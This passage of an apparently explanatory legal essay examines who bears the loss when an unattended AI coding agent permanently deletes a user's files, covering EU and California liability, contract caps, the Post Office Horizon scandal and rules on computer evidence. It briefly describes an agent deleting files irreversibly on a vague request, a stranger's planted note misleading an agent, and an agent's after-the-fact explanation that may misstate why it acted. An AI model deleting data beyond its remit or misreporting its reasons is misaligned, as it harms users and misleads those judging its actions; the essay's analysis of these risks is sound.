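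If she lives in the EU, she has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The firm's report and invoice can establish the damage. A transcript containing the `rm` command at the right time would connect the agent to the loss, especially if an operating system record matched it. To prove the defect, she would argue that people are entitled to expect that an unattended agent won't permanently delete old files because of a vague request. She could ask for the classifier's verdict and the vendor's reports of similar incidents. If the vendor had them and refused to disclose them, the court would presume the defect.

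The vendor would have several possible answers:

- **Ana asked for it.** The transcript shows her request but no request to delete anything. "Tidy up" gives the vendor an argument, though a weak one if its own classifier rules treat such wording as too vague.
- **Ana was careless.** She ran the agent overnight without a backup. A court can reduce her compensation or refuse it if her own fault contributed to the damage.
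- **A stranger's note misled the agent.** If a defect in the product also contributed, the directive does not reduce the vendor's liability to ana because a third party played a part.
- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** The directive allows this defence in principle, but published tests of agents and classifiers already show that they make this kind of mistake.
- **The files were for work.** If the vendor proves this, her claim under the directive fails for those files, however bad the design was.

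In California, ana would also have to persuade the court that the agent is a product and that her files are property for which she can recover. She could propose an alternative design that moves files to a recoverable folder whenever nobody is present to approve their deletion. Under one of California's tests for defective design, the vendor has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks once she shows that the design caused her loss. The vendor could argue that ana was partly at fault, but AB 316 would prevent it from using the agent's autonomy as a defense.

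American law has no general rule that a product is presumed defective when its vendor withholds evidence. Courts can order disclosure and punish a party that disobeys. If a vendor loses electronic records that it should have preserved for a federal case, the court may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the vendor, but only if the vendor meant to deprive the other side of them. The loss of a log that expired under an ordinary schedule before anyone complained would rarely meet that test. Ana should therefore copy the transcript and write to the vendor at once, asking it to preserve whatever it holds.

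### How contract terms shift the loss

Software contracts commonly supply a program "as is", exclude liability for lost data and cap damages at the fees the customer has paid. If Ana pays 20 euros or dollars a month and the vendor's terms cap its liability at one year's fees, she could recover at most 240 of a 4,000 loss under those terms.

| Who lost the files | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
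| Ana, private files | The cap cannot limit a claim under the directive | The cap may leave ana with 3,760, unless a court refuses to enforce it |
| Ana's company, business files | The directive does not apply, so the company may recover only 240 | The company may recover only 240 |

The difference comes from Article 15 of the directive, which bars contracts from excluding or limiting the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. In the business cases, other national or state rules might override the cap. For instance, California generally does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, but an ordinary design mistake does not fall into either category.

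Contracts can also shift losses that a deployer's own customers suffer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them. If ana's agent deletes a client's files, the cap in the vendor's terms does not bind the client, who never accepted them. Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers add that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent. But if ana agreed in the terms to reimburse the vendor for claims arising from her use, the vendor could pay the client and then demand the money back from her.

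Having ana accept a warning before she turns off the approval prompts is a weaker way to shift the loss to her. Her acceptance can be evidence that she knew of the risk, but under the directive it cannot waive her claim for a defect. Malware can also accept the warning, so a log entry showing that it was accepted does not prove that ana did so.

A large company can negotiate a higher liability cap and a promise that the vendor will preserve its records as soon as the company reports a loss. It can also buy insurance or require the vendor to carry it. Ana usually has to accept the standard terms, so she depends much more on the vendor's defaults and on whether she still has a copy of the transcript.

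## The Post Office Horizon cases and computer records in court

If Ana's dispute reaches a court, the judge first decides whether the agent's transcript is admissible, meaning that the court may consider it. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides its weight, meaning how far to believe it. British courts convicted hundreds of people largely because they gave too much weight to records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system.

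### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

Sub-postmasters run local post offices, usually as independent business people under contract to the Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon in their branches, and the technology company Fujitsu supplied and supported the system. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt. Some sub-postmasters paid it from their savings. Others signed accounts showing money they did not have, to keep trading, and the Post Office then used their signatures as evidence of false accounting.

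The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) accepts that the evidence behind the convictions was false because of faults in Horizon. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk by statute in 2024.

Five years earlier, a group of sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates had won a civil case against the Post Office. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. Its replacement was only slightly better at first. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs and the years they affected branches.

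Horizon's Dalmellington bug left a screen open after a branch had scanned in a delivery of cash, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. A branch that had received £8,000 could appear to have received £32,000, leaving a £24,000 shortfall in its accounts. The sub-postmaster had pressed the key each time, so a log could accurately record the key presses and still overstate the cash received.

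The Post Office kept denying such problems during the trial, even though its own expert agreed that Horizon had numerous bugs. Fraser called this approach "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the Earth is flat", according to Computer Weekly.

Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete a branch's transaction data remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had denied this for years. In the original version of Horizon, support staff could add a transaction that looked as if the sub-postmaster had entered it at the counter. Evidence from Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee and whistleblower, helped establish what support staff could do.

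Sub-postmasters could print reports in the branch, but Fujitsu kept the detailed audit data and a list of known errors. A sub-postmaster who suspected a bug or a remote change therefore needed records from the company whose software or staff might have been at fault.

Agents can create a similar problem without anyone interfering, because some transcripts label instructions from other sources with the role "user". But Ana can edit the transcript on her own disk, whereas sub-postmasters could not edit Fujitsu's audit data. A court therefore has reason to be careful about records from either side.

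### The presumption that the computer was working

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set conditions for using computer records as evidence in criminal cases in England and Wales. Anyone who relied on a record had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the record inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

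The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. Since the repeal took effect, courts have presumed under common law that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Ministry of Justice, if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the record has to prove that it was.

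This burden is light on paper but heavy for someone who cannot examine the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A sub-postmaster could testify that she took no money, but she could not name the bug that created the shortfall, so her denial looked the same as a guilty person's. The academic project Probable Futures concludes from this that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove the system reliable.

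Reinstating section 69 might not achieve that. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, although she had no technical knowledge of the computer. A prosecutor could presumably have found a Post Office manager to give similar evidence about Horizon. The section would have helped sub-postmasters only if courts had insisted on hearing about known errors and remote access.

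### What has followed the 2025 call for evidence

In January 2025, the British government asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, including text messages, emails, photographs and reports of data extracted from phones.

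An agent's transcript has entries on both sides of that line. Ana's typed request is much like a text message, while the model's commands are clearly generated by software. The harness's label for who approved a command is harder to place, because a program produced it but it is meant to record what a person did. If a court treated the whole transcript as captured material, such a reform would not cover the entries most likely to mislead. If the court split the transcript, it might presume that the harness had attributed the request correctly and require proof only for the commands.

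The consultation closed in April 2025. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through that bill. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, arguing that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew the amendment and proposed a different one in March. According to Hansard, it would have abolished the presumption and made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

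The March amendment answers the government's main practical objection. Ministers had said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could slow down prosecutions. Under the amendment, routine records would have been admitted without extra work unless the other side had a reasonable ground for a challenge. Baroness Kidron, in a speech also reported in Hansard, treated the prevalence of computer evidence as a reason for change, asking how it could remain "above the law". Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, added that criminal courts still function in France, Germany and India, which all demand more proof of reliability.

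Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment too, which left the presumption in place. Arbuthnot had met the minister, Baroness Levitt, and got the impression that she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. Such rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system before trial, but they may not be able to change what is admissible. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine the admissibility of expert evidence, which remained a matter for the common law. The same reasoning might apply to computer records. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, promised to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

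In the March debate, according to Hansard, Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Amending the presumption alone would not solve this. If Ana's employer had to prove that the harness worked, the employer could call the vendor's engineer as a witness, and Ana would still need the vendor's fault reports to question the engineer properly.

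Old software makes access harder still. Lord Beamish described the first appeal over Capture, the Post Office's system before Horizon, which ran from floppy disks rather than over a network. When he first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information about Capture, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked. Parties to a dispute about an agent could face the same difficulty much sooner, since OpenClaw changed how it stored transcripts within months.

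### Authenticity and reliability in the United States

American federal courts have no general presumption like the English one. Whoever offers a record has to authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what they say it is. This standard is low, because the judge does not have to be convinced that the record is genuine or that its contents are true.

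Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most for machine records:

- Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate a record by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that it produces an accurate result.
- Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to do this in a written certificate, so that nobody has to testify in court merely to authenticate the record.
- Rule 902(14) allows a certificate for data copied from a device or file, usually on the basis of matching digital fingerprints.

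A party that uses a certificate must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the committee, includes a draft note stressing that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and does not assure reliability. The opponent can still object that the system produced the wrong information.

The phrase "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found 19 federal opinions on the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. In only two of them had a party used the rule to authenticate evidence. In 13 of the 19, the court or a party mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge, which can authenticate a record without proof that a device is accurate.

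In some of these cases, the certificates were inadequate. A court in New York refused to admit in advance all of the government's spreadsheets of encrypted messages, because the certificate did nothing to show where the data came from or that it was reliable. A court in Mississippi held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating, because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A certificate for an agent's transcript could face the same objection if the person signing it wrote only that the file came from Ana's laptop.

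### The proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid these requirements by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would prevent this. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the public comment period as August 2025 to February 2026.

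Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule to cover only the products of artificial intelligence and to require notice before trial. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

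The redraft is not in force, and the committee did not ask for it to go out for comment. The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn, and Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October. The Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* includes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not Rule 707. According to the *Texas Law Review* essay, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2029. It may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Utah has gone ahead alone, and the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) have included a Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence since 6 March.

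People disagree about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness had searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and had found none by January. Civil liberties lawyers and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. These claims could both be true, because the second includes older AI such as facial recognition, and many evidence rulings never appear in published opinions.

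The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The committee thinks hearsay rules probably do not fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

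For a local agent, the choice between these proposals matters more for the model's explanation than for the command. A command such as `rm reports/2024.csv` is part of the event in dispute, not an opinion about it. Rule 707 would probably not apply, since no expert would be needed to say that the agent issued the command. But if the model wrote the next day, "I deleted the file because Ana told me to", a party could offer that sentence as a finding about the cause. Both Bellin and the committee want courts to examine this kind of output before a jury hears it. The "confession" of the agent at PocketOS would be another example.

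### A transcript offered against Ana

Suppose Ana's employer accuses her of deliberately destroying `2024.csv`. It offers a transcript from her laptop in which an entry labelled "user" reads "delete reports/2024.csv", followed by the `rm` command and a successful result. Ana says she wrote only "tidy up the reports folder".

In an English criminal trial, the prosecution could call the examiner who copied the session file and rely on the presumption that the harness was working properly. Nobody from the vendor would have to attend unless Ana produced evidence of a possible fault. The vendor's list of bug fixes might be enough. If the session took place in early 2026, she could point out that Claude Code sometimes failed to save messages typed while the agent was working. That might explain why a later message, "leave the 2024 file alone", was missing, but not why the record contained a deletion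 instruction she says she never wrote.

The presumption is also too narrow for the prosecution, because it covers only whether the computer was operating correctly. A harness that stores a sub-agent's instructions under "user" is operating as its developers intended, so the court could accept that the program worked correctly and still have no proof that "user" meant Ana. Her lawyer would do better to explain what the label means than to look for a malfunction.

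In an American federal court, the employer would probably need two certificates or witnesses. One could be a forensic examiner's certificate under Rule 902(14) that the copy has the same hash as the file on the laptop. That certificate would not rule out edits made before the file was copied, though a hash chain witnessed by an outside party could help reveal them.

Somebody else would have to explain how the harness writes its transcripts. The vendor's engineer is the obvious person to sign a Rule 902(13) certificate, but the vendor may want the court to blame Ana rather than its product. An independent examiner who had tested the same version, as Gruber and Hilgert did with OpenClaw, would have less reason to favour either side. The employer's IT administrator can say where the file was and who used the laptop, but probably not whether the harness records instructions accurately. If Anthropic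 held a server transcript, only its staff could explain how the company had captured and stored it.

Ana's typed words would not usually raise a hearsay problem, because American rules let a party offer an opponent's own statements against her. But that rule applies only if the words are Ana's, and she denies writing them. The judge could admit the entry if a reasonable jury could find that she wrote it, and the jury would then decide whether she did.

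Ana might also claim that somebody had used an AI model to invent the entry. The committee has drafted a rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but is holding it in reserve. Under the draft, Ana would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the entry. The employer would then have to show that the entry was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as images and sound, but it would not apply if somebody had typed the false entry in an ordinary text editor, even though the forgery would look the same and do Ana the same harm.

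### What Ana could ask to see

The sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's audit data and list of known errors. Ana needs the equivalent for the agent, and most of it is in other people's hands:

- the original file and the examiner's notes, not just a printout of selected messages
- the harness's version number and the faults the vendor knew about at the time
- the instruction files, saved rules and scheduled jobs that could have put text under "user"
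- any telemetry on how the harness approved the command
- the model provider's copy of the session
- a list of the people and programs that could change the agent's settings remotely

The note to draft Rule 707 also suggests examining what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Ana's lawyer could ask the same questions now, whatever happens to the rule. An agent's output would be hard to reproduce.

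Disclosure rules, including those for liability claims against the vendor, determine how much of this she gets. Litigation over chatbots suggests that courts will order a company to hand over its logs if the case justifies it. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, and in November to produce 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI objected on grounds of privacy and relevance. The case offers little guidance on whether to believe such logs, because the two sides were not arguing about their accuracy or who had typed a particular prompt.

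With all this material before the court, several facts could still be in dispute:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What Ana could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The copy matches the file on the laptop | Matching fingerprints | Whether somebody edited the file earlier |
| The harness recorded the session correctly | The presumption in England; a certificate or witness in the United States | Known faults and missing messages |
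| Ana wrote the instruction | The "user" label, her account and any copy on her phone | Whether a file, a scheduled job, malware or another person supplied it |
| The command deleted the file | The result in the transcript, and an operating system log | Whether another program deleted it first |
| Ana meant to destroy that file | The wording of her request and her other messages | Whether she thought it was a duplicate or expected a backup |

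A vendor's assurance that its harness hardly ever makes mistakes is weaker evidence than it appears, because courts see only the sessions that went wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harness runs a million sessions in a year and falsely records the user as ordering a harmful deletion in one session out of 100,000. That makes 10 false records. Suppose also that 20 users really do order a harmful deletion that year and later deny it. If all 30 disputes reach a court, the record is wrong in a third of them, although the harness was right in 99.999 per cent of sessions. The Post Office's assurances that Horizon was robust had the same weakness, because the sub-postmasters on trial were those whose accounts had not balanced.

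On those figures, and with no other evidence, the chance that Ana gave the order would be two in three. That could be enough for her employer to win a civil claim, which requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, but it would be far too low for a criminal conviction. The judge could properly admit the transcript in either case.
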